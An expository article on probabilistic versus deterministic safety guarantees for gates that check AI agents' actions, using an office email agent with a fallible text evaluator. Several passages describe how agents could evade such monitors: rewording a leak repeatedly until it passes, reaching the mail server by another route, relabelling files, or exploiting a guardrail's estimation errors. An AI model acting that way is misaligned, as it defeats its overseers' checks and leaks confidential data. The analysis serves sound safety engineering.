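# Probabilistic and deterministic safety invariants when the evaluator can miss violations

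## Safety invariants, and what a fallible checker changes

A safety invariant is a property that must hold in every state of a system, or for every action it takes, for as long as the system runs. For example, a railway interlocking enforces the invariant that two trains are never on the same stretch of track at once. Software usually enforces an invariant with a gate, which allows or blocks each proposed action according to the verdict of an evaluator, the component that judges whether the proposal is safe. If the evaluator never passes an unsafe proposal, the designers can claim a deterministic invariant, meaning that the property holds without exception under stated assumptions. Often, though, nobody can write an exact test for the property, and the evaluator is a learned model that misses some unsafe proposals. The designers can then still claim a probabilistic invariant, meaning that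 the probability of a violation, for a stated unit (such as one email) and over a stated period of operation, is at most a stated number.

### Safety properties and inductive invariants

The term "safety property" comes from the theory of computer programs, where Leslie Lamport described it informally in 1977 as a requirement that some "bad thing" does not happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal definition. It treats an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P begins with a finite sequence of states that cannot be extended to any execution in P. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards repairs it. Emailing a confidential document to a stranger is a good example, because the sender can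 apologise and ask for deletion but cannot undo the disclosure.

A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every email a user asks for is eventually sent. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A gate that blocks everything satisfies any safety property about outgoing email but is useless, so an assessment of an evaluator has to count its false alarms as well as its misses.

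Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, went on to connect safety properties formally with the way people prove them, which is by an invariance argument. The prover picks a condition I that a single state can satisfy or fail, and shows two things:

1. I holds in the start state s₀.
2. Whenever I holds in a state and the system takes a permitted step, I also holds in the next state.

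A condition that meets both requirements is an inductive invariant. It holds at the start and after each step, so it holds in every state the system can reach. Most of the work is in proving that each step preserves the condition, and the prover can split this proof up by kind of action. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes a method that does this automatically for planning problems. The method generates one lemma per kind of action, stating that the action leads from a valid state to a valid state, and prompts a language model for the proofs.

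### An office agent with two checks

One example is an office agent, a language model that drafts and sends 500 emails a day for a company's staff. Each draft is a proposal that goes through two checks before it reaches the mail server. The label rule blocks any draft with an attachment labelled confidential. The text evaluator, a second language model, reads the body and judges whether it has confidential content. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related case, in which an assistant emails contracts to an outside vendor and may also send data that the vendor has no right to see.

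Let the state sₜ be the record of everything the agent has sent after t decisions. The label invariant is that no email in the record has an attachment labelled confidential. At the start the record is empty, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds for sₜ and the agent proposes another draft. If the gate blocks the draft, the record stays as it was. If the gate passes the draft, the label rule has checked every attachment and found no confidential label, so the longer record also satisfies the invariant. The invariant therefore holds for any number of emails.

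A condition can be true in every state the system can reach and still fail the step requirement. Suppose drafts wait in a queue after the gate has passed them. The condition "no labelled attachment has gone out" then allows a state in which a labelled file is in the queue, and the next step sends it, which breaks the condition. The gate prevents the system from entering that state, but the step requirement covers every state that satisfies the condition, reachable or not. The fix is to prove the stronger condition that no labelled attachment has gone out and none is in the queue.

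Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, use the same two cases to prove that a guardrail for AI agents is safe. Their system checks each proposed action against fixed safety axioms using a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. A blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and a permitted one respects the axioms. They state that the proof requires every action to go through the monitor, the agent to have no way to alter the axioms, and the formal description of an action to match what the action does. The proof above for the office agent has the same requirements, so it no longer guarantees safety if the agent can reach the mail server by another route or relabel a file.

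The proof for the label rule assumes nothing about how the agent behaves, so it holds even if the agent is careless, hostile, or replaced by a different model. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) states the general proposition that safety holds for any source of proposals if a trusted verifier must accept each step before the system applies it. The label rule's proof does not cover confidential files that somebody forgot to label. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that its declared invariants are always preserved, but acknowledges that the system will enforce a badly specified invariant and misbehave in the real world.

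### The line that fails for a learned evaluator

The text invariant is that no email in the record has confidential content in its text. Two parts of the proof work as before, since the record starts empty and a blocked draft doesn't change it. The remaining case, where the evaluator passes a draft, requires that every draft it passes is safe. This follows from how the label rule works, but a language model passes some unsafe drafts, and even one, perhaps an email that discusses an acquisition under an internal code name, breaks the induction.

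A statement about probability can take its place. Let the base rate π be the share of all drafts that are unsafe before any check, and let the false-negative rate, or miss rate, β be the share of unsafe drafts that the evaluator passes. The probability that a given draft is unsafe and the evaluator passes it is then πβ, the residual violation rate. The text invariant can break only at a step where both things happen, so bounding the chance of a violation reduces to bounding the chance of such a step.

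Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) make this substitution in a more general setting in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. Their gate issues a certified set of acceptable actions before each decision and switches to a safe mode if the proposed action is outside that set. A violation can then occur only if the certified set contained an unsafe action at some step or the safety argument made at design time was wrong, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of those failures.

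The probabilistic guarantee is weaker than the deterministic one partly because it covers only a single decision. The chance of at least one violation grows as decisions accumulate, whereas the deterministic proof held equally for one email and for a million. This limit is common in practice. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

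The new line also makes the argument depend on the agent again. π is how often the agent writes unsafe drafts, and β depends on what kind of unsafe drafts they are. The risk also depends on whether the agent tries again after a block. Wan and colleagues show that a test with a 5% chance of admitting each bad candidate, independently of the others, admits at least one of ten with probability 40% and at least one of fifty with probability 92%. If the office agent rewords the same leak ten times, and β = 0.02 applies independently to each version, the leak gets out with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, about 18%. If the evaluator's errors on the ten versions coincide completely, the probability stays at 2%. Wan and colleagues' remedy is the certified set. However an agent picks its proposals, its greatest possible chance of getting an unsafe one through is exactly the chance that the set contains an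 error. This works where a designer can describe the safe actions in advance, but it is hard to see how anyone would do that for all the emails an office might need to write.

Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that enforcement must remain formal because language models' outputs lack formal guarantees. That is good advice for the label invariant, but the text invariant has no formal rule, so the choice is between using an evaluator that makes mistakes and enforcing a different, narrower property.

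A claim about a whole period of operation needs three more symbols. The horizon T is the number of decisions the claim covers, which is 182,500 for a year at 500 emails a day. The tolerance ε is the largest probability that the invariant allows for one or more violations over the horizon. Because β can only be estimated from test cases, a bound comes with a confidence level 1 − η, which is how often the procedure would yield a true bound over repeated test samples.

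### The verdict against the truth

Suppose one draft in a thousand has confidential content in its text (π = 0.001), the evaluator misses 2% of these drafts (β = 0.02), and it flags 1% of the harmless ones (the false-alarm rate, α = 0.01). Out of a million drafts, we would then expect the following.

| | Draft unsafe | Draft safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator passes it | 20 | 989,010 | 989,030 |
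| Evaluator flags it | 980 | 9,990 | 10,970 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The residual violation rate is πβ = 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000 drafts. At 500 drafts a day, that is one leak every 100 days on average.

The chance that a passed email is unsafe differs from the residual rate because its denominator includes only passed emails. By Bayes' rule it is πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α)), here 20 out of 989,030, or 2.02 in 100,000. The two figures are close only because the evaluator passes almost everything. If it flagged half of all harmless drafts, the residual rate would still be 2 in 100,000, but the chance that a passed email is unsafe would double to about 4 in 100,000. In the original example, a reader who takes "misses 2%" to mean that 2% of passed emails are leaks overestimates the rate by a factor of about a thousand.

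Flags are much less reliable than passes. Only 980 of the 10,970 flags are correct, about 9%. The office sees five or six flags a day, and roughly one every two days is a real leak. If a human reviewer makes the final decision on flagged drafts, seeing ten false alarms for every real leak may well lead that reviewer to approve them without checking carefully. The gate as a whole would then miss more leaks than the evaluator does.

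The imbalance comes from the base rate, and it can make acceptances unreliable instead of flags. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) describes a checker that accepts 90% of correct conclusions and 1% of incorrect ones, in a population where only 1% are correct. Of the conclusions it accepts, 47.6% are correct. Its acceptances are unreliable because correct conclusions are rare, just as the office agent's flags are unreliable because violations are rare.

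### What papers count as "positive"

In the table above, a positive would naturally mean a flag, as in a medical test. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call denying an unsafe action a true positive and authorising one a false negative. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that accept or reject a system's changes to its own parameters, and defines the true-positive rate as the share of safe changes accepted. The text evaluator's true-positive rate is 0.98 if a positive means a flag and 0.99 if it means an acceptance. Someone who read the 0.99 as the share of unsafe drafts caught would put the miss rate at 1% instead of 2% and underestimate the residual violation rate by half.

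The letters clash as well. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses chains of checks on a model's answers and gives α and β almost the reverse of their meanings above. With "correct" read as "safe", the translations are these:

| Quantity for the office agent | Value | Symbol | Scrivens | Han | *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
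| Share of unsafe proposals that pass | 0.02 | β | δ | α | f |
| Share of safe proposals that pass | 0.99 | 1 − α | TPR | β | v |
| Share of all proposals that are unsafe | 0.001 | π | none | 1 − p₀ | 1 − π |

Scrivens also uses α and β, for constants in an inequality that have nothing to do with error rates.

### Two meanings of "deterministic"

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so a text evaluator built on one can return different verdicts on the same draft. If an operator removes that randomness, the evaluator gives the same verdict on the same text every time, but its miss rate may not change. The unsafe drafts it misses are then a fixed set, and it misses them every time. The probability in πβ now comes entirely from which drafts the agent happens to write.

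"Deterministic" can mean that a check always gives the same output for the same input, or that its guarantee has no exceptions. A check can have either property without the other. For example, a program might search at random for a proof that a draft is safe, and pass the draft only after checking such a proof. It may block a draft on one run and pass it on the next, but it is still sound, meaning that it never passes an unsafe draft if its assumptions hold.

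The literature uses "deterministic" in both senses. Wan and colleagues call a verifier deterministic when its computation uses no fresh randomness. In their analysis, such a verifier can still err because its estimate of the system's state can be wrong. Wu and colleagues use the word both for the fixed translation of actions into formulas and for the guarantee that every reachable state is safe. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) uses it only for the guarantee, meaning the absolute absence of failures, and calls such a guarantee infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain. This conflicts less with Wu and colleagues' position than it seems to, since their theorem holds only under assumptions that exclude much of that uncertainty.

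In "deterministic invariant", "deterministic" describes the guarantee. Repeatability alone provides little protection, as an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues shows. A classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of containing sensitive company information and another a probability of 0.25. Given those scores, a monitor with a cut-off of 0.50 will always treat both messages as not sensitive and let the agent send material based on them to an outside service.

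A check that uses randomness also needs a different kind of probability statement. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) calls an algorithm Δ-sound if it returns "true" only when the property holds with probability at least 1 − Δ, taken over the random samples it draws. A new run draws new samples, so it may correct an earlier mistake. The repeatable text evaluator gives the same result each time it runs on the same draft, and β is a frequency over drafts.

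## How to state a safety property as a probability bound

A designer who replaces the text invariant with a probability bound must make six choices. Two bounds with the same numerical value can guarantee very different things depending on these choices.

To state the bound, the office must first define a violation. It could count one when the agent writes an unsafe draft, when the evaluator passes one, or only when an outsider reads the email. For the office agent, a violation is an email that goes out with confidential content in its text. The office must also choose a unit. One leak per 50,000 emails, one per 100 days and 3.65 per year are the same rate, though the first sounds much safer. The horizon T has to be finite here, because if every draft carries the same small chance of a leak, independently of the others, the chance of never leaking falls towards zero as the number of drafts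 grows. The office then chooses the tolerance ε and the confidence level 1 − η. Finally, it must decide what to assume about the proposals, for example that the agent's drafts come from the same mix as the test drafts. A bound that assumes nothing about them would also cover an agent that searches for the evaluator's weak spots, but it is much harder to establish.

A complete statement for the office agent might be that, with 95% confidence, the probability of sending any email with confidential text in the next 182,500 drafts is at most 0.01, provided these drafts come from the same mix as the test drafts. The evaluator in the example is far from good enough to meet this bound, since the office should expect three or four leaks a year.

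### Five forms of the claim

1. P(unsafe and passed) = πβ = 0.00002. This is the residual violation rate, the share of all drafts that become leaks. People misread it as a grade for the evaluator. But an evaluator that passes everything (β = 1) gives the same figure if only one draft in 50,000 is unsafe.

2. P(unsafe given passed) = 20/989,030, about 0.0000202. This is the share of sent emails that are leaks, which is what an auditor of the outbox would find. It is tempting to credit the evaluator with the 99.998% of sent emails that are safe, but 99.9% would be safe with no evaluator at all.

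3. P(passed given unsafe) = β = 0.02. This form needs no base rate, so a tester can estimate it from a collection of unsafe drafts without knowing how often the agent writes one. The common mistake is to read it as the share of sent emails that are leaks.

4. P(any violation within T) ≤ ε, here with T = 182,500 and ε = 0.01. This allows a 1% chance that the year contains a leak. Someone who reads it as permission for 1% of emails to leak would accept 1,825 leaks. The form also treats a year with one leak and a year with fifty alike, so an office that cares about the number of leaks has to bound that too.

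5. With confidence 1 − η, the rate is at most r. Suppose testers give the evaluator 1,000 unsafe drafts and it misses 20. A standard calculation then gives the statement "with 95% confidence, β is at most 0.029". The usual misreading is that β has a 95% chance of being at most 0.029.

The two probabilities in the last form describe different things. The 0.029 is an upper bound on β, the rate at which the evaluator passes unsafe drafts. The 95% describes the testing procedure. If many teams each drew their own 1,000 unsafe drafts and did the same calculation, at least 95% of them would get a true bound. β is a fixed number, which is either below 0.029 or not. Testing 100,000 drafts would let the team claim more confidence or a tighter bound, but it wouldn't change how often the evaluator misses leaks.

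*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the probability that an agent stays safe from the confidence in the estimate of that probability. Its monitor uses a learned model of the agent to predict whether the agent will reach an unsafe state. The paper calls the model correct if, with probability at least 1 − η over the runs used to learn it, its estimate of the chance of staying safe is within a fixed margin of the true chance. (The paper writes δ for η and ε for the margin, so its ε is not a tolerance for violations.) The driving experiments used models learned from 30 runs each, which the paper acknowledges is well below the number needed to certify a model as correct in this sense. In those experiments, the monitor therefore gives a probability of staying safe without a confidence level.

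### Averages and guarantees for each kind of input

A miss rate of 2% is an average over unsafe drafts, and the rate can be much higher for some kinds of draft than for others. Suppose 90% of the office agent's unsafe drafts quote a confidential document word for word, and the evaluator misses 0.5% of these. The other 10% refer to a secret project by its code name, and the evaluator misses 15.5% of these. The average is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.155 = 0.02. If the company then starts negotiating an acquisition and all the unsafe drafts use code names, the miss rate β rises to 0.155 without any change to the evaluator.

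A marginal guarantee is about the average over all inputs, and a conditional guarantee holds separately for each kind of input. "The evaluator misses at most 2% of unsafe drafts" is marginal. "It misses at most 2% of the unsafe drafts that quote documents and at most 2% of those that use code names" is conditional, and it still holds if the mix of the two kinds changes. Testing a conditional guarantee takes more unsafe drafts, because the tester needs enough of each kind, and the guarantee protects only against changes in the mix of the listed kinds.

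If the kinds are made so fine that the guarantee holds for each individual draft, it is no longer probabilistic for an evaluator that always gives the same verdict on the same text. The chance that such an evaluator misses a particular unsafe draft is either 0 or 1, so a miss rate of at most 2% on every unsafe draft means that it misses none, which makes it a sound check. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, make a related point about a layer that decides whether a robot may act in its current surroundings. The layer gives a yes or no for each input, and probability applies only to a population of inputs.

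### Frequencies and degrees of belief

So far the probabilities have been frequencies, which a tester estimates by counting. For some safety claims there is nothing to count, because the event has never happened or the system is new. A probability can then express how strongly someone believes the claim.

Such degrees of belief appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain them with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes how far to trust the forecaster and is separate from the forecast itself. The forecast could also be a probability, as could a safety claim. For example, a safety officer might be 80% confident in the argument that the chance of a leak this year is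 at most 0.01.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three ways to include the probability. A developer can state it in the claim and argue for it there, attach it to the argument as a whole, or rely on a standard that links a required level of care to a level of risk. They note that no such standard exists for frontier AI. The first two trade off against each other. On the same evidence, "the agent will never leak" deserves less confidence than the weaker claim "the agent will leak at most four times a year".

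High confidence in a long argument requires even higher confidence in each of its parts. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a safety case, which claims that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim rests on seven components, all of which must be true. For 95% confidence in the whole, the assessors would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiply the seven confidences or subtract the sum of the seven doubts (1 minus each confidence) from 1. Barrett and colleagues say both methods assume that the components are independent, but only multiplication needs this assumption. The chance that at least one component is false never exceeds the sum of the doubts, however the components are related.

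It is also unclear where the individual confidences should come from. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts and estimate how likely eight objections to the safety case were to hold up. The average estimates ranged from 19% to 73%, with standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points across ten runs. This is good evidence that the method gives repeatable answers, but showing that they are accurate would require a record of how often objections rated 70% likely did hold up.

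### A bound from rival hypotheses

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a third source for the probability. Before each action, a program computes an upper bound on the chance that the action causes harm in that situation by comparing rival hypotheses about how the world works, called theories. One theory, τ*, is true, but nobody knows which.

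The motivating example is a committee whose members each hold a different theory, all equally compatible with the data. If the committee averages its members' predictions of harm, it can badly underestimate the risk when the member with the true theory is in the minority. Going by the most pessimistic member ensures that the estimate is never too low, but a large committee will nearly always contain somebody who expects disaster, so it would block almost everything. The method therefore takes the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that are still plausible.

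A theory's plausibility here is its posterior weight, which is its weight after the program has seen the data. The program gives each theory a starting (prior) weight, multiplies it by the probability the theory assigned to the data, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

The simpler of the two main results assumes the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The program picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. With enough data, the true theory τ* has a larger posterior weight than every other theory. If the program picks a different theory, that theory must predict more harm than τ*, because its product is larger despite its smaller weight. The chosen theory's prediction is therefore at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof shows that this holds after some finite number of observations but does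 not establish how many, so an operator can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees later. The second result drops the assumption, in four steps:

1. If the data come from τ*, the quantity 1/P(τ* | data) does not rise on average from one observation to the next.
2. A gambler in a fair casino has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying her money by 20. By the same reasoning, the posterior weight of τ* has at most a probability η of ever falling below η times its prior weight P(τ*).
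3. The program ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction κ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. (Bengio and colleagues write α for κ and δ for η.)
4. If κ is less than ηP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − η the set of kept theories contains τ* at every step. The highest prediction of harm in the set is then never below the true one.

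Suppose the office agent drafts an email that mentions "Heron", and the program has three theories about the name, each with a starting weight of one third.

| Theory about "Heron" | Posterior weight | Chance that the email is a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Project known to a few customers | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Secret acquisition | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The weighted average is about 0.07, so a gate that used the average and blocked anything above 0.1 would send the email. For 95% confidence, κ has to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.0167. With κ = 0.016, the program keeps all three theories, the bound is 0.95, and the gate blocks the email. With κ = 0.05, the program drops the acquisition theory, and the bound falls to 0.60 and the confidence to just under 85%.

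Bengio and colleagues tested the method with many more than three theories, in a simulated game where an agent chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards and an explosion ends the game if a reward exceeds a threshold. The program gives equal prior weight to 1,024 theories, each a possible reward vector, so 95% confidence requires κ below about 0.00005. When κ was near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When κ was near 1, the guardrail let most actions through, and the agent often died. In between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average. The theorem gives a useful confidence level only when κ is near 0.

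The bound limits the risk from each individual action, which a marginal miss rate cannot do, and it holds at all steps simultaneously with probability 1 − η. The risk of harm the gate allows still adds up over many actions. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent whose every action has a 0.1 chance of causing an explosion would die within 25 actions with probability 0.93.

The guarantee also requires that τ* has a weight above zero and that the program computes the weights exactly. Bengio and colleagues expect that a neural network would have to estimate the weights in practice, and they list its errors as an open problem, including the danger that the agent learns to exploit them. The network would then be a learned evaluator that can miss violations, so somebody would have to measure its false-negative rate.

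Solko-Breslin and colleagues also compute an upper bound on risk before each action, but they start from the probabilities that classifiers assign to facts about the data, so the bound is only as reliable as those probabilities. In their example, two messages have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being sensitive, each below the cut-off of 0.50. If nobody knows how the two are related, the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as the sum, 0.70. A monitor that compares this sum with a global limit of 0.50 would block an action that sends both messages.

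### Failure on demand in engineering

Engineers have used a number like β for decades, called the probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, covers equipment such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when the pressure becomes dangerous. Engineers call that event a demand, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system then fails to act. If an unsafe draft is a demand on the evaluator, the evaluator's probability of failure on demand is β.

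The standard sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 to the strictest, SIL 4. A guide by the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs defines SIL 1 as a probability of failure on demand from 0.01 up to 0.1, and SIL 2 as one from 0.001 up to 0.01. With β = 0.02, the text evaluator would be in SIL 1.

However, those bands are for systems that face at most one demand a year, and the evaluator faces about 180, one for each unsafe draft the office agent writes (182,500 × 0.001). For systems that face more frequent demands, the standard instead limits the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. The office's 3.65 leaks a year come to about 0.0004 per hour. The limit for SIL 1, the weakest band, is 0.00001 per hour, so the evaluator falls short of it by a factor of about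 40.

Meeting the target number would not be enough either. According to the engineering company ABB, engineers who verify a SIL also check the architecture, including how many hardware faults the system can tolerate, and its "systematic capability", which concerns how its makers designed it. For systematic capability, the standard requires suitable quality control, testing and failure analysis. These requirements matter a great deal for a learned evaluator, because one that misses the same drafts every time behaves more like a system with a design fault than like a relay that may fail at random as it ages. Spare copies of the evaluator would miss the same drafts.

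### Temporal logic and contracts for agents

Researchers who write formal specifications for agents often use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In one version, computation tree logic, the text invariant is AG ¬leak, which means that on all possible paths (A) and at every point along them (G), there is no leak. A probabilistic version, PCTL, replaces "all" with a probability bound. The office's target for the year becomes P≥0.99 [G≤182,500 ¬leak], which means that the system avoids a leak for 182,500 steps with probability at least 0.99. This is the fourth form above with ε = 0.01.

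To evaluate such a formula, a program needs a model of how the system moves from state to state. *ProbGuard* estimates the chance of each transition by counting transitions in past runs. Each state records a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. During operation, the monitor computes the chance of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The chance of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

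That threshold only triggers a warning, which the agent can ignore, so it does not guarantee that the agent stays safe with probability 0.9. In the household tests by Wang and colleagues, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%. A stricter setting that stopped the agent reduced it by 94% but left more tasks unfinished.

The probability can be computed exactly if a model of the environment is given in advance. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that queries a language model for its action in every reachable state and passes the result to Storm, a program that computes the probabilities. The method requires a language model whose action depends only on the current state and a finite model of the environment, which nobody has for everything an office might write about.

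Another common format is the contract, which combines an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its behaviour when the assumption holds. In the probabilistic contracts of Bensalem and colleagues, the guarantee holds with at least a stated probability. For the office agent, the assumption might be that the drafts come from the tested mix, and the guarantee might be that β is at most 0.029. If the mix changes, the guarantee no longer applies. Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no certification where it is achievable, but argue that it is not even well defined for a whole system built on a language model. They also warn that standard statistical guarantees do not apply directly to agents, since each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps.

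*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard constraints from soft ones. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if two conditions hold whenever the contract's preconditions are met at the start of a session. With probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard constraint during the session. Also with probability at least p, the share of soft constraints it meets recovers within k steps whenever it falls below 1 − δ. The text invariant has to be a hard constraint, because recovering within k steps would not undo a leak, and its tolerance is ε = 1 − p per session.

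Bensalem and colleagues describe the same three parameters differently, calling 1 − δ a confidence level. In the definition, δ is the shortfall in soft constraints that the contract tolerates, so δ = 0.05 does not mean 95% confidence. The definition contains no confidence level, so anyone who estimates p from test sessions has to add one.

Other contracts don't use probabilities. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that can enforce a rule such as "send a confirmation after each refund". If the agent doesn't send the confirmation before the session ends, the contract fails. This works because a program can recognise refunds and confirmations exactly, as it can confidentiality labels.

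Probabilistic specifications still seem to be rare in research on agents. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 rely on temporal logic and only one, *ProbGuard*, on probabilistic methods. The true number of probabilistic studies is probably somewhat higher. When they repeated their search in September 2026, Dantas and colleagues found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed. One describes ShieldAgent, a guardrail that, according to Wang and colleagues, uses probabilities to judge how relevant each safety rule is.

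## How to estimate the false-negative rate

The office needs an estimate of β before it can use any of these bounds. It can test the evaluator on drafts that reviewers already know are unsafe, or it can look for leaks among the emails that the evaluator has let through. The first method needs far fewer labels. The second uses real traffic, but it often needs too many labels to give a useful estimate.

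### Tests on known violations

Suppose testers run the evaluator on n unsafe drafts and it misses k of them. The natural estimate of β is k/n, but a safety claim needs an upper bound, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934). This is the "standard calculation" that gave "at most 0.029" for 20 misses in 1,000.

The calculation asks which miss rates are compatible with the test result. If the miss rate were b, the number of misses in n independent test drafts would follow a binomial distribution, so the testers can work out the probability of seeing k misses or fewer. The higher b is, the smaller this probability. The bound is the largest b for which it is still at least η:

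U(k, n, η) = the largest b such that P(Bin(n, b) ≤ k) ≥ η

The bound is below the true β only if the test produces so few misses that the chance of getting that few or fewer was less than η, and this happens with probability at most η. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the same bound for the failure rate of tools such as personal-data detectors. They write it as the 1 − η quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which statistical software computes directly.

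If the evaluator misses nothing, the probability is (1 − b)ⁿ and the bound is 1 − η^(1/n). At 95% confidence the bound is very close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

| Unsafe drafts tested | 95% upper bound on β with no misses | 95% upper bound on β with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

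A team that collects the minimum of 300 unsafe drafts can show β ≤ 1% only if the evaluator catches every one. Even an evaluator with a true miss rate of 0.5% would do that only 22% of the time, so the team should collect more.

Only unsafe drafts count towards n. If testers took 300 of the office agent's drafts at random, there would be a 74% chance that none was unsafe. In that case, "no misses in 300 drafts" would be no evidence about β. To get 300 unsafe drafts this way, testers would have to label about 300,000 drafts.

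In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the miss rate comes from far fewer test cases than the false-alarm rate. Auto mode uses a learned evaluator to decide whether a coding agent may run a command without asking its user. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, but a miss rate of 17% on only 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. If 17% means 9 misses, the 95% upper bound on β is 28%. Simon Willison, a software developer, has since cited a figure of 11% for the cases that auto mode would not have prevented. Even if those cases were of the same kind as the 52, the two figures would be weak evidence of an improvement, because an evaluator with a true miss rate of 11% would miss 9 or more of 52 actions about one time in nine.

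The bound also requires that the test drafts played no part in building the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator misses 3 of 300 drafts, and its designers rewrite its prompt until it catches all 300. They can't use that result to claim that β is at most 1%, because they chose the prompt for its success on those drafts. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) makes this separation a condition of all its guarantees. Once designers have used a set of labels to improve a system, they need fresh labels to certify it, unless they planned for repeated testing in advance. Anthropic tuned the first stage of its evaluator on its set of real actions, so the miss rates on that set may be somewhat too low.

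### How low a rate testing can show

The office's target was at most a 1% chance of any leak in a year. The agent writes about 182.5 unsafe drafts a year, so the target is met if β is at most about 0.000055 (0.01 / 182.5). To show this by the rule of three, the testers would need about 55,000 unsafe drafts without a miss, which the agent would take about 300 years to write.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, without further assumptions, any procedure that certifies a miss rate of at most b with confidence 1 − η after seeing no misses needs at least log(1/η) / log(1/(1 − b)) drafts. With fewer drafts, an evaluator whose miss rate is slightly above b would pass the test with probability greater than η. For b = 1% and 95% confidence, the minimum is 299 drafts.

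Software engineers ran into the same limit decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as flight controls, for which the requirement can be one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. It concludes that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They pointed out that, without other evidence about a program, a period of operation without failure gives only about a 50% chance that the program will run for the same period again without failing. Likewise, if we start by treating all values of β as equally likely, a text evaluator that has caught 300 unsafe drafts in a row has about a 50% chance of catching all of the next 300.

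The same problem arises with violations by language models, where each trial takes more computation. *SCARCE* (2026) describes plain sampling as prohibitive even for a single image classifier and infeasible for conversations of several turns. It proposes using data to learn where the rare violations lie, based on the internal representations of a model that judges safety. This could greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but it is unclear whether it would find violations that the judge misses.

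Testers of an evaluator have one advantage over testers of flight software because they can generate their own test cases. A language model could write 55,000 unsafe drafts in a short time. The bound would then apply to drafts like those, and its usefulness would depend on how closely they resembled the agent's own.

### Why live traffic hides the misses

Live traffic contains the real mix of unsafe drafts, but most offices can't estimate β from it because they review only the drafts the evaluator flags. In the million drafts of the first table, reviewers who read all 10,970 flagged drafts would confirm 980 leaks, all of which the evaluator had caught. From these leaks alone, they would calculate a β of zero whether the evaluator had missed 20 leaks or 20,000.

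Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs when doctors give the definitive examination only to patients who test positive, so the figures leave out patients whose disease the test missed.

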